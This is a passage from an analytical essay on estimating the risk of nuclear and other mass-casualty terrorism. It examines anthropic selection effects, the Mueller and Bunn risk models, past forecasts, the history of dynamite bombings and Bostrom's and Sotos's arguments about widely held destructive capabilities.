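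The correlation is odd, because a group's wish to destroy a city does not make uranium any easier to steal. Non-use should, if anything, push the two judgements apart. Someone who is confident that groups could build a bomb has to explain why none has used one, and the obvious explanation is that they did not want to. That is the conclusion of the argument from non-use, yet Ellingsen names nobody who held it. (The sceptics whom Brian Jenkins described in 1977 came closer.)

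People can accept both claims without being inconsistent. Ellingsen thinks a capable group would have a "modest but certainly non-zero probability of success", and if success is that unlikely, several willing groups could easily have failed. The two judgements may also go together because a group that thinks a bomb is within reach is more likely to want to try. But people may hold both simply because both support their side of the debate. *Nuclear Terrorism Redux* (2010) sorts that debate into "conventionalists", for whom an attack is a matter of time, and "skeptics", who think people overstate the danger. Someone arguing that the danger is real has to show both intent and ability, and a sceptic, who needs to refute only one of them, has no reason to concede the other. Karl-Heinz Kamp, one of the sceptics in Ellingsen's survey, argued in the 1990s both that terrorists generally want attention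 more than bloodshed and that a weapon would be extremely hard to get. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier were still disputing both points years later.

The graph shows a small sample, and Ellingsen says that its positions are approximate. Acton also helped to supervise the thesis it comes from, so his post is not an independent check. Still, the graph gives a reason for caution about treating one expert's views on capability and motives as separate evidence. If a physicist who thinks bombs are easy to build adds that terrorists would surely use them, the second opinion may be based more on the first than on any knowledge of terrorists. Ellingsen suspected that the debate might never end unless an attack settled it, and he assumed in his own analysis that the terrorists were willing.

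### Histories with nobody left to observe them

The calculations above also assume that someone would be alive to notice an attack. *Observer selection effects*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that an observation selection effect arises when some property of a thing is correlated with the observer being there. For example, if a slow queue takes twice as long as a fast one, a person who joins each equally often spends two thirds of their waiting time in the slow one, so while waiting they will usually find themselves in the slow queue without having been unlucky.

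With catastrophes, the difficulty is that people can look back only on histories that left someone alive. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's long survival therefore does not by itself show that cosmic disasters are rare. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Given that humanity is still here, the chance that the catastrophe happened is

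*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is the formula for willing groups again, with *P* in place of *w* and 1 − *Q* in place of *s*. Catastrophes that killed everyone drop out of the calculation, just as the willing groups that succeeded did earlier. Ćirković and his co-authors divide *P* by this figure to measure how far survivors would underestimate the danger. If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, the ratio is 5.5, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero.

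The effect is negligible for a single nuclear bomb. Ellingsen cites an estimate by Bunn and colleagues that a bomb at Grand Central station in New York would kill about 500,000 people, or roughly one in 16,000 people worldwide. Even if *Q* is the chance that a randomly chosen person survives, the correction is less than 0.01 per cent. Unless the attack set off a war between nuclear states, almost everyone would survive and could learn of it, so the fact that no such attack has been reported is ordinary evidence.

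For a weapon that could kill everyone, however, *Q* might be close to zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. On this view, people could learn nothing about whether anyone was willing to use such a weapon from the fact that nobody had, because nobody would be alive to observe a history in which someone did.

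In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024) rejects this conclusion. He agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their long survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. An earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defended the straightforward reading of the record, though its author worried about missing something.

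Suppose, for example, that volcanic eruptions kill everyone nine times in ten, and that people look back on eleven periods with one eruption. A history with one eruption and some survivors is about 72 times more probable if the true rate is one eruption every eleven periods than if it is one every two. Survivors would typically find a rate of about one in eleven even if the true rate was one in two, so it may seem that they should multiply what they find by 5.5. But humanity would probably not have lasted eleven periods at the higher rate.

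People who defend the selection effect often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, which catches no small fish whether or not the pond has any. Thomas replies that the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, whereas the survival of many generations depends heavily on how often deadly eruptions happen. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Someone on Earth knows the same facts about its history, and Thomas sees no reason why living there should change the conclusion.

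Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it depends on how people should reason when the number of observers is itself a matter of chance, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. Nobody needs to settle that question for a single bomb, but anyone who is reassured by the past non-use of a weapon that could end humanity has to accept Thomas's view or another that gives the same result.

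Even then, non-use would be of limited comfort, because it would again show only that few groups had been both willing to use the weapon and successful in doing so. A new weapon would also have a short record. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual chance above about 26 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level.

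## Estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism, and how they have fared

The formula for updating on non-use includes a willing group's chance of success. The last section used invented figures for this, but several specialists have tried to estimate it. The two best-known calculations both split a nuclear attack into steps and multiply the chances of success at each step, yet the chance of success for an attempt is more than 50,000 times higher in one than in the other.

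### Mueller's twenty hurdles

In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) listed twenty hurdles for a group trying to make a bomb from stolen or illegally bought uranium, the route most experts consider most likely. The group has to find a poorly guarded source, corrupt insiders, get the material across borders, keep a skilled team loyal and hidden, build a device it cannot test, and bring it to the target.

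Mueller first gave the group an even chance of clearing each of the twenty hurdles, which he thought absurdly generous. Its chance of clearing them all would then be one in 1,048,576. At one chance in three per hurdle, which he considered somewhat more realistic, it would be one in 3,486,784,401. Even a hundred attempts at the more generous odds would have a combined chance of only about one in 10,000. He called the exercise tentative, and perhaps only illustrative.

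The answer depends enormously on the chance at each hurdle.

| Chance at each hurdle | Chance of clearing all twenty |
|---|---|
| One in three | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |
| 95% | 1 in 3 |

The estimate also depends on how finely the list divides the task. Mueller remarked that he could have split his fifth hurdle, the handover of the uranium, into three. At even odds for each, that would have cut the group's overall chance to a quarter of his figure, although its task would have been the same. Shorter lists give much higher figures. Mueller cites Michael Levi, who assumed ten barriers with an 80 per cent chance of passing each and got about 10 per cent, and Brian Jenkins, who assumed three at even odds and got 12.5 per cent. Nobody can judge whether even odds are generous without knowing how much work each hurdle involves.

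Allison replied that Mueller had misunderstood how to assess this kind of risk. He argued that a group would finish some of the steps before it tried to get any material, so the chance of success at those steps is 100 per cent for any group that makes the attempt. He considered other steps unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. He also rejected Mueller's assumption that the owners of the material would notice its theft, since owners had often failed to report thefts.

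The objection about unnecessary steps is good, but its effect is limited. Even without ten of the twenty hurdles, a group with even odds at each of the rest would have less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The point about early steps also leaves most of the difficulty in place. If only groups that already have a competent team count as making an attempt, each attempt is more likely to succeed, but there are fewer attempts.

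A more damaging problem is that the hurdles are not independent. Mueller tried to choose independent ones but admitted that he had not fully succeeded. A group that has cleared the first ten is probably unusually capable, so its chances at the next ten are better than average. Suppose that one group in a hundred is very competent and has a 90 per cent chance at each hurdle, while the others have 50 per cent. The average chance at each hurdle is 50.4 per cent, which would give about a one in 900,000 chance of clearing all twenty if the hurdles were independent. But the true chance for a group picked at random is about one in 800, nearly all of it due to the very competent groups.

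Mueller answered such worries by saying that even if his estimate of one in 3.5 billion were a thousand times too low, the chance would still be one in 3.5 million. That is fair if the odds of clearing each hurdle are as low as one in three. But he offered no measurements to support those odds, and the table shows how quickly the overall chance rises as they increase.

### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) starts with the number of groups that want a bomb and have some chance of getting one. Its example has two such groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, for an expected 0.6 attempts a year. In the model, a group can try to get a weapon or material in four ways.

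| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, the chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material. Bunn then allows a 0.4 chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb, and a 0.7 chance that it decides to use the bomb and manages to deliver it. An attempt therefore ends in a nuclear explosion with probability

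0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an attack is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

or 3.4 per cent. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29 per cent.

Bunn called these values "one plausible estimate", said that nobody could calculate the answer reliably, and invited readers to use their own. He showed that halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of making a working bomb reduces the risk over a decade from 29 to 8 per cent.

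Sceptics object that the inputs are guesses. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that Bunn's figures for the black market draw on only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which got any nuclear material. They also object that such models treat terrorists' choices as fixed numbers that an expert supplies at the start, although terrorists change their plans in response to new defences. To know how likely a group was to try the black market, the expert would have to understand its whole strategy, which is much of what the model is supposed to help people find out.

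The known history slightly constrains one input, the yearly chance that a group makes an attempt. Bunn counted three to six known attempts over the previous fifteen years, which for two groups is a yearly chance of 0.1 to 0.2 each. He chose 0.3 to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, his model would give a risk of about 11 to 21 per cent a decade.

The same history is much weaker evidence about the chance of success. If one attempt in five obtains material, as Bunn assumed, six attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time. The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda are therefore consistent with both his assumption and a chance of one in a thousand.

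Mueller and Bunn disagree surprisingly little about how often groups will try. Mueller thought hundreds of attempts unrealistic but could imagine "a dozen or so", though he doubts that many groups want a bomb. Bunn's example implies twelve attempts in twenty years. Their results differ almost entirely because they disagree about how capable groups are, and so how likely each attempt is to succeed. A group facing twenty hurdles would have Bunn's 5.6 per cent chance of success if it had an 87 per cent chance of clearing each one.

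### The forecasts

Other specialists gave estimates without showing a calculation. In a 2004 book, Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade "more likely than not" on the current path. In March 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. That amounts to 89 per cent over a decade.

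The most widely quoted forecast came from a survey by Senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked to secure Soviet weapons. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) re-examined the survey. Lugar and his staff picked 132 experts in late 2004 and 2005, and 85 replied. Their average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years was 29.2 per cent, and the median was 20 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The question also covered attacks by governments, though 79 per cent of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out.

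Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who cited it ignored the warning. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected examples in an appendix to the re-examination. One paper presented the 29.2 per cent as the chance of an attack on the United States. A headline announced a 70 per cent chance of a "nuclear terrorist act", but Lugar's 70 per cent was for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical attacks combined. The journalist Carl Bialik complained in 2005 that arms experts naturally lean towards overstating the risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable.

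Allison later noted that Bunn's model and Lugar's survey both gave 29 per cent. Bunn had called the match a coincidence. The two figures also measure different things, since Bunn's excludes attacks by governments. Allison was one of the experts Lugar surveyed, so his own forecast and the survey's average are not fully independent evidence.

By late 2026 nobody had carried out a nuclear attack. The table shows how probable that outcome was under each forecast. Allison and the experts Lugar surveyed looked only ten years ahead, so their figures in the last column assume that the risk continued at the same rate afterwards.

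| Forecast | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Under 50% | Under 25% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 (average) | 71% | 50% |
| Bunn, 2006 | 71% | 50% |
| Garwin, 2007 | 11% | 1% |

Garwin's forecast has done badly. If he was right, the chance of getting this far without an attack was about one in ninety. Allison's has done poorly, but a decade without an attack is weak evidence against him, because an event with a chance of just over one half fails to happen nearly half the time. Bunn's figure has hardly been tested, because it implies an even chance of two decades without an attack.

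A record with no attacks always favours whoever gave the lowest estimate. The record so far is twice as likely if the chance was practically zero, as Mueller put it, than if Bunn's estimate was right, and nearly ninety times as likely than if Garwin's was. It would take almost ninety years without an attack for the likelihood ratio against Bunn's estimate to reach twenty, whereas the ratio against Garwin's reached twenty in about thirteen.

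### Forecasts with a condition attached

Allison has a defence that Garwin lacks, because his forecast applied only if governments stayed on "autopilot", doing no more and no less than they were doing at the time. They did more, most visibly through the nuclear security summits, so Allison can say that his condition did not hold and that the quiet decade does not count against him. He might add that warnings like his were part of the reason, as he argued about Kennedy and the spread of the bomb to states.

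Mueller asked who could say exactly what the "current path" had been. His complaint is reasonable. Some government is always doing something new about nuclear security, so a forecaster who has not said how much action would be enough can decide afterwards that enough was done. Allison had attached a similar condition in 1995, when he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of that decade "in the absence of a determined program of action".

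Bunn also estimated the risk if governments did act. He assumed that better security would halve the success rate of thefts, make black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed, and discourage a fifth of attempts. This reduced the risk from 29 to 14 per cent a decade. At the lower risk, the chance of twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack was about 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at the higher one. The absence of an attack is therefore slightly more probable if the security work succeeded, but the difference is far too small to show that it did.

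In 2008 a commission set up by Congress, with Allison among its nine members, forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". Mueller thought such action next to impossible, which would make the forecast almost unconditional. But it is still hard to score, because "weapon of mass destruction" can cover a great deal. Mueller mentions an Illinois man who was convicted of attempting to use such weapons after he bought fake hand grenades from an informant. If only attacks that kill large numbers of people count, the forecast failed. Booker and colleagues write that none of the attacks in Lugar's survey, which included major biological and chemical ones, had happened by 2024.

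### What eighty-one quiet years rule out

The record also sets a limit without any expert's help. Suppose that private groups carry out nuclear attacks at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 is

*e*^(−81*r*)

This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.037, so the rate is below about 3.7 per cent a year with 95 per cent confidence. "Confidence" means that if the rate were higher, a quiet run this long would happen less than one time in twenty.

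Garwin's 20 per cent is far above the limit, and Bunn's figure is just below it. But the calculation assumes that the danger has been constant since 1945, which few people on either side believe. Bunn thought there was a reasonably strong case that no group was both interested and capable until the late 1980s, when Aum and al-Qaeda began to form. If so, the first four decades provide no evidence about the risk from such groups. Counting only from 1988 leaves 38 years and raises the limit to about 7.9 per cent a year, high enough to include a rate slightly above one chance in two per decade.

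Either way, a long enough period without a nuclear terrorist attack makes a high rate hard to believe, but it fits a rate of one in a thousand, one in a million or zero almost equally well.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Downes and Hobbs conclude that trying to put a number on the chance of nuclear terrorism is misguided. The annual estimates they found range from one in three billion, from Mueller, to more than one in two, from Allison, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. They borrow a distinction between three kinds of risk from the risk scholar John Adams. People sense some risks directly, such as a hot stove, and learn of others through science, such as cholera, which has plenty of cases to study. The third kind is "virtual" risk, where there is too little relevant experience for anyone to calibrate a judgement. Downes and Hobbs give the example of invasion by hostile aliens,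 and put nuclear terrorism in the same class. They would still use models to organise thinking and find out where experts disagree.

Kocher takes a similar view in the blog post *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?* He suspects that the odds are very low, but thinks nobody can say with confidence even whether they exceed 1 per cent in a decade. Gary Ackerman commented on the post that he had run a months-long study in which experts from many fields revised their answers over several rounds, and that its results resembled those of the earlier surveys. Kocher replied that agreement among experts means little if none of them has a way to make accurate predictions.

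The gap of nine orders of magnitude overstates the disagreement, partly because the two figures measure different things. Allison's better-than-even odds were for a decade, which is about 7 per cent a year, while Mueller's figure was for a single attempt. Correcting for this leaves most of the gap, but the size of what remains depends heavily on which of Mueller's illustrations one uses. With his even odds at each hurdle and Bunn's rate of attempts, the gap shrinks to about five orders of magnitude. Much of this still enormous gap comes from multiplying twenty unmeasured probabilities as if they were independent. That method is doubtful, but its use at one extreme does not show that every estimate is equally baseless.

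There is more evidence about nuclear terrorism than about an alien invasion. Two groups have tried to get a bomb, police have seized stolen material, and physicists know what a weapon requires. The absence of an attack so far also makes some estimates much less believable than others, as Garwin's forecast shows. Downes and Hobbs are right that nobody can defend a figure as exact as 29 per cent, and Bunn never claimed to. The evidence still supports a rough upper limit on the risk, but not a lower one.

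The lack of a lower limit matters for policy. Allison argues that the consequences would be so terrible that it makes little difference whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance in a decade means an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which would justify substantial spending on guards and locks. The expected loss falls to only about $2 million a year with Mueller's even odds and Bunn's rate of attempts.

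Waiting will not settle which of these is closer to the truth, since it would take some 3,000 years without an attack to reach a likelihood ratio of twenty against a risk of 1 per cent a decade. Scouras suggests in *Framing the Questions* that the more tractable question is whether studying the risk can be useful to policy even if nobody ever finds the exact figure. It probably can if the study concentrates on single steps. For instance, governments can test whether the owners of nuclear material would notice a theft, which affects several of Mueller's hurdles.

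## Weapons that private groups can easily make

Estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism differ widely, mainly because nobody knows how often a serious attempt would succeed. This uncertainty is much smaller for a weapon that almost anyone can buy or make. Someone willing to use such a weapon has less reason not to try and a better chance of succeeding, so *s* in the formula for updating on non-use is fairly high. The number of attacks is therefore a much better guide to how many people want to attack.

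### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, after experimenting with nitroglycerine in a shed behind his family's house in Stockholm. It was the first high explosive that was stable and safe to set off, and builders wanted it for work such as clearing railway routes. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, notes that the public could buy explosives from a hardware shop or by post, and that dynamite sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound. She calls such technologies "open", because they spread through trade and ordinary people find new uses for them. Nuclear weapons are "closed", because governments develop them in secret and limit who may work on them.

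Revolutionaries soon began using dynamite. The Russian group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881, and in the same decade the Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, attacked targets in Britain. Anarchists made bombing part of their "propaganda by the deed", violence intended to inspire others to revolt. Cronin's book on the subject counted 1,291 reported bombings, according to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Another review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Power to the People*, says the bombings took place in 52 countries. The great majority happened within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This suggests that people used dynamite where they could easily get it, though the factories were probably also near mines and industrial cities, where labour disputes were common.

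Even so, there were few bombings for such a cheap weapon. Hammes gives a total of 216 by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. That total is almost certainly incomplete, because The New York Times reported about one bombing a month in Chicago alone in 1908. But even ten times as many would be only about thirty a year in a country of tens of millions of people.

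Most of the attacks also killed few people. In *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, Jensen (2009) calculates that, outside the Russian Empire, anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 between 1880 and 1914, with guns and daggers as well as bombs. (Cronin writes of thousands killed or injured, but she seems to include Russia and other groups.) The anarchists' choice of victims had far more effect. Between 1894 and 1912, anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government.

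Russia was very different. According to Jensen, it had no anarchist terrorism before the revolution of 1905. In 1906 and 1907, political killers murdered about 4,000 people. If the historian Anna Geifman's estimates are right, anarchists killed at least half of them, more than ten times as many people as anarchists killed outside Russia in thirty-five years. Russian revolutionaries had been using dynamite since at least 1881, so a new weapon cannot explain the change. The revolution had brought something close to civil war, which made more people willing to kill, and the partial collapse of the state made it easier for them to escape punishment.

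### What ended the bombings

Cronin credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe. By Hammes's summary of her argument, bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate dynamite, until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Jensen's dates make regulation look less decisive. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium all passed laws against the criminal use of explosives between 1883 and 1886, yet the 1890s were far more violent than the 1880s. Most of the bombings of the 1890s were in countries that had not passed such laws early, such as France, Spain and Italy, which fits Cronin's view, but anarchists also bombed Belgium despite its early law.

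Jensen thinks good police work prevented some attacks, especially in Britain and, after 1900, in Italy, but he gives more weight to politics. In France and Italy, trade unions and legal strikes gave discontented workers another outlet. The Italian leader Giovanni Giolitti also refused to pass special laws against anarchists and tried to keep would-be assassins out of the newspapers. Spain relied on repression. After an uprising in Barcelona in 1909, its authorities tortured prisoners and executed Francisco Ferrer, a well-known anarchist educator. His execution made him a martyr, and attacks in Spain continued.

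Three countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. But if Jensen is right, bombings declined in France and Italy mainly because fewer people wanted to carry them out. Dynamite therefore became less of a threat even though it remained widely available. Relying on motive is still risky, since with the same weapon available, one place had a handful of deaths a year and another had thousands.

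### How often people attack now

In *How big are risks from non-state actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rose Hadshar used the Global Terrorism Database to calculate average yearly rates of terrorism for 2010 to 2019. Worldwide, there was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people. In the European Union, Britain, the United States and a few other rich countries, there was about one for every 3 million.

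The Western rate means roughly 300 attacks a year in a population of some 900 million, most of whom could get a car or a knife. Vehicle attacks were only a small part of the total, even though a man with a rented truck had killed more than 80 people in Nice in 2016 and jihadist propaganda had long encouraged sympathisers to make simple attacks.

Sympathisers far outnumbered attackers. Among Muslims in Britain and the United States who told pollsters that suicide bombing was sometimes justified, Hadshar found a rate in the low tens of attacks per million people a year. At 20 per million, 50,000 people with that opinion would account for one attack a year. The highest rate she found, about 60 per million, was for self-described Northern Irish nationalists. The rates for environmentalists and for American opponents of abortion were below 0.1. Attacks were rare in every group, but she warns against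 using these figures to rank them, because she had to define the groups in different ways and some of the surveys were poor.

The difficulty of getting weapons cannot explain much of this, since these are so easy to get. Most people who approve of political violence evidently do not want to commit it themselves, or not if it would mean prison or death.

### Do terrorists try to kill as many people as they can?

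Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that even most attackers are not trying to kill as many people as possible. Only 35 per cent of the more than 19,000 incidents in a database covering 1968 to 2004 injured anyone. Individuals with no organisation behind them and little time to prepare have killed dozens, while terrorist groups with more money and time have usually killed fewer people. Branwen explains this by arguing that the groups do not care much about the number of deaths, because if they did, they would choose simpler and deadlier methods.

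In a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Branwen suggests that people join terrorist groups mostly for friendship and status. He quotes a study of 28 well-known campaigns in which attacks on civilians never achieved the group's stated aims. Groups also turned down generous compromises and fought rivals whose programmes were identical to their own. Brian Jenkins thought terrorists limited the killing to protect their political aims, but Branwen doubts that most of them pursue those aims seriously.

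Branwen doubts that incompetence explains why terrorists kill few people. He agrees that most terrorists are incompetent, and gives many examples, but he thinks stupidity could explain the choices of one group and not those of nearly every group for a century. The deadlier methods he has in mind also require very little skill. That seems right, although impulsive people may lack the judgement to choose a simple plan over an exciting one.

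Policing must also account for some of the low toll. Jensen describes several Italian plots that informers exposed in time. But police are much better at finding a conspiracy that takes a year and involves ten people than one person who attacks a day after deciding to. If policing were the main explanation, simple attacks should be far more common than they are.

The most important reply is that a few attacks cause a large share of the deaths. The September 11 hijackers killed about 157 people each. Branwen treats their attack as a fluke, and it was unusual, but its planners wanted to kill thousands and worked for years to do so. A low typical death toll is good evidence about the typical terrorist, but it does little to rule out a small number of people who would kill a million if they could, and one such person could do it with a sufficiently powerful weapon. Hadshar expects attacks by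 people who want to kill everyone to be far rarer than terrorism in general, because most groups have political goals that require survivors. But with 8 billion people in the world, she does not find the figures reassuring.

### Easy nukes

Nick Bostrom considers the danger from those rare people in a thought experiment where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering this in 1933 and trying to keep it secret. If Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, they would probably ignore him, but if he explained, he would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why. After a few cities had been destroyed, states might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people for owning them. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version.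 In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

The argument depends on how many people would use such a bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred. He offers no survey or count, but Hadshar's figures allow a rough check. Over thirty years, her rate for the West adds up to about one attack for every 100,000 people. If a different person carried out each attack, Bostrom's figure would require about one attacker in ten to be willing to destroy a city. That share may be too high, since most attackers do not kill anyone, but it is not absurd. Even a figure a hundred times lower than Bostrom's would leave about eighty such people in the world.

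The damage private groups could do would depend on the weapon. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. He thinks most cities would probably survive this, although a rich organisation like Aum Shinrikyo would be much more dangerous. If five such people could instead make a weapon that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team in the world would have to succeed.

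### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that *E* people or organisations hold a weapon, and that each has the same independent chance *P* of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*

The table shows the results when *P* is one in ten million.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one use in a year | Median wait for the first use |
|---|---|---|
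| 9 | About 1 in a million | 770,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 69 years |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10 million | 63% | 8 months |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 25 days |

The table shows only how the risk of an attack changes with the number of holders if all are equally restrained. A rate of use too low to notice among nine holders makes an attack practically certain among 100 million. The first row is not an estimate for the nine nuclear-armed states. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, so one in ten million is surely far too low for governments.

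In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applied the same reasoning to whole civilisations to try to explain why astronomers have found no others. He defines *E* as the number of people or organisations able to end civilisation, and assumes that the first use of that ability ends it. The chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

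Sotos puts *E*, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about two today (the leaders of the United States and Russia), and worries that biotechnology will raise it. To estimate how far, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million, of which some 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If 180,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so every year, the median survival time would be about 39 years. With a million people and a yearly chance of one in a billion each, it would be about 700 years.

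The rate of one in ten million comes from an earlier model by J. Cooper. It is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. (Sotos reports that Cooper's imaginary population of 10 billion lasted 8,000 years on average. At that rate it would suffer about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so his summary must leave something out.)

### Testing the model

Sotos acknowledges that his model is simple. Its result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the holders act independently. The dynamite bombers did not, because successful attacks won new recruits and repression provoked revenge. Copying could not change Sotos's result, because in his model the first attack leaves nobody to copy it. But a war or a popular movement could make many holders more dangerous at once, which would concentrate the risk in those years.

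Uncertainty about *P* makes more difference. Sotos writes that any spread of values around the average would shorten survival. This is true if the holders differ from one another, because a single holder who is certain to use the weapon is enough to cause disaster, but not if the uncertainty is about a rate that they all share. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be zero or one in five million, an average of one in ten million. With 100 million holders, the chance of surviving a year is then about 50 per cent, compared with 0.005 per cent in the table. Disaster is therefore nearly certain only if we are sure that *P* is not much lower than assumed. Bostrom would say that *P* cannot be zero, and the history of dynamite supports him, but it does not show how far above zero *P* is for a weapon that could kill everyone.

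Sotos also keeps *E* and *P* constant in his main model. He shows that if the number of holders, *E*, grew by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190. He does not examine changes in *P*, although people's willingness to kill rose suddenly in Russia after 1905 and fell in Italy and France.

In the model, every attack succeeds once someone starts it. Sotos allows for defences by counting only people who could overcome them, and he argues that defences will usually lag behind because someone has to invent, manufacture and distribute each one in time. But if difficulty and defences together meant that only one attempt in a thousand worked, the median wait with 100 million holders would rise from 25 days to about 69 years. Governments could use that time to improve their defences, and might eventually close the vulnerability.

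### Biology, the disputed middle case

People disagree about whether biological weapons are more like dynamite or more like nuclear weapons. Sotos and Bostrom fear they are becoming like dynamite. Medicine gives many people a good reason to learn the underlying science, and biological weapons require no ingredient as scarce and closely guarded as fissile material. Sotos cites a 2016 warning from the American president's science advisers that technically competent individuals, as well as states, might soon be able to use biotechnology to cause serious destruction.

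The historical record of biological weapons looks more like that of nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons, which apparently made nobody ill. In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a specialist with access that hardly anyone else had. Sotos's count of 180,000 authors is therefore a poor measure of how many people could cause a catastrophe, and he says himself that far fewer engineer organisms.

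The rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence about motive because capability is so uncertain. The evidence would be limited even if all 180,000 authors had been capable. Eight years without an attack by any of them would, at the usual 5 per cent level, rule out only a yearly chance per person above about one in 480,000. A rate twenty times lower would fit the record very well and would still be alarming if millions of people were able to attack. The selection problem also applies, since people who have trained for years in a laboratory may be steadier than those who could use an easier technique.

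Motive is also irrelevant to accidents, which Sotos includes in *P*. He cites evidence that a virus preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide epidemic in the late 1970s, apparently by accident.

Bostrom's proposals would make biology a more closed technology. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies, so that customers would order DNA instead of owning the machines that make it. These measures would cost little compared with a pandemic, but they would become much less effective once dangerous techniques no longer required special equipment.

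### Bostrom's remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four remedies for dangerous inventions in general: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing well enough to stop nearly every attack in advance, and creating a world authority that can make every state cooperate. He thinks halting technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up work on defences.

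He expects little from changing what people want, estimating that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers it would take to ruin civilisation is uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving their number makes a difference only in the narrow range of cases where there would otherwise have been just enough of them. Ćirković, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, is more hopeful. He proposes deradicalisation programmes to shrink the group and a map of future technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. The decline of anarchist bombing in France and Italy suggests that political change can reduce the number of attackers by much more than half. But it did not reduce the number to zero, as would be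 necessary with the worst weapons.

The remaining option is policing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officials to watch. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. It would have to be in place before the dangerous invention was made, because someone might use a method within days of its publication.

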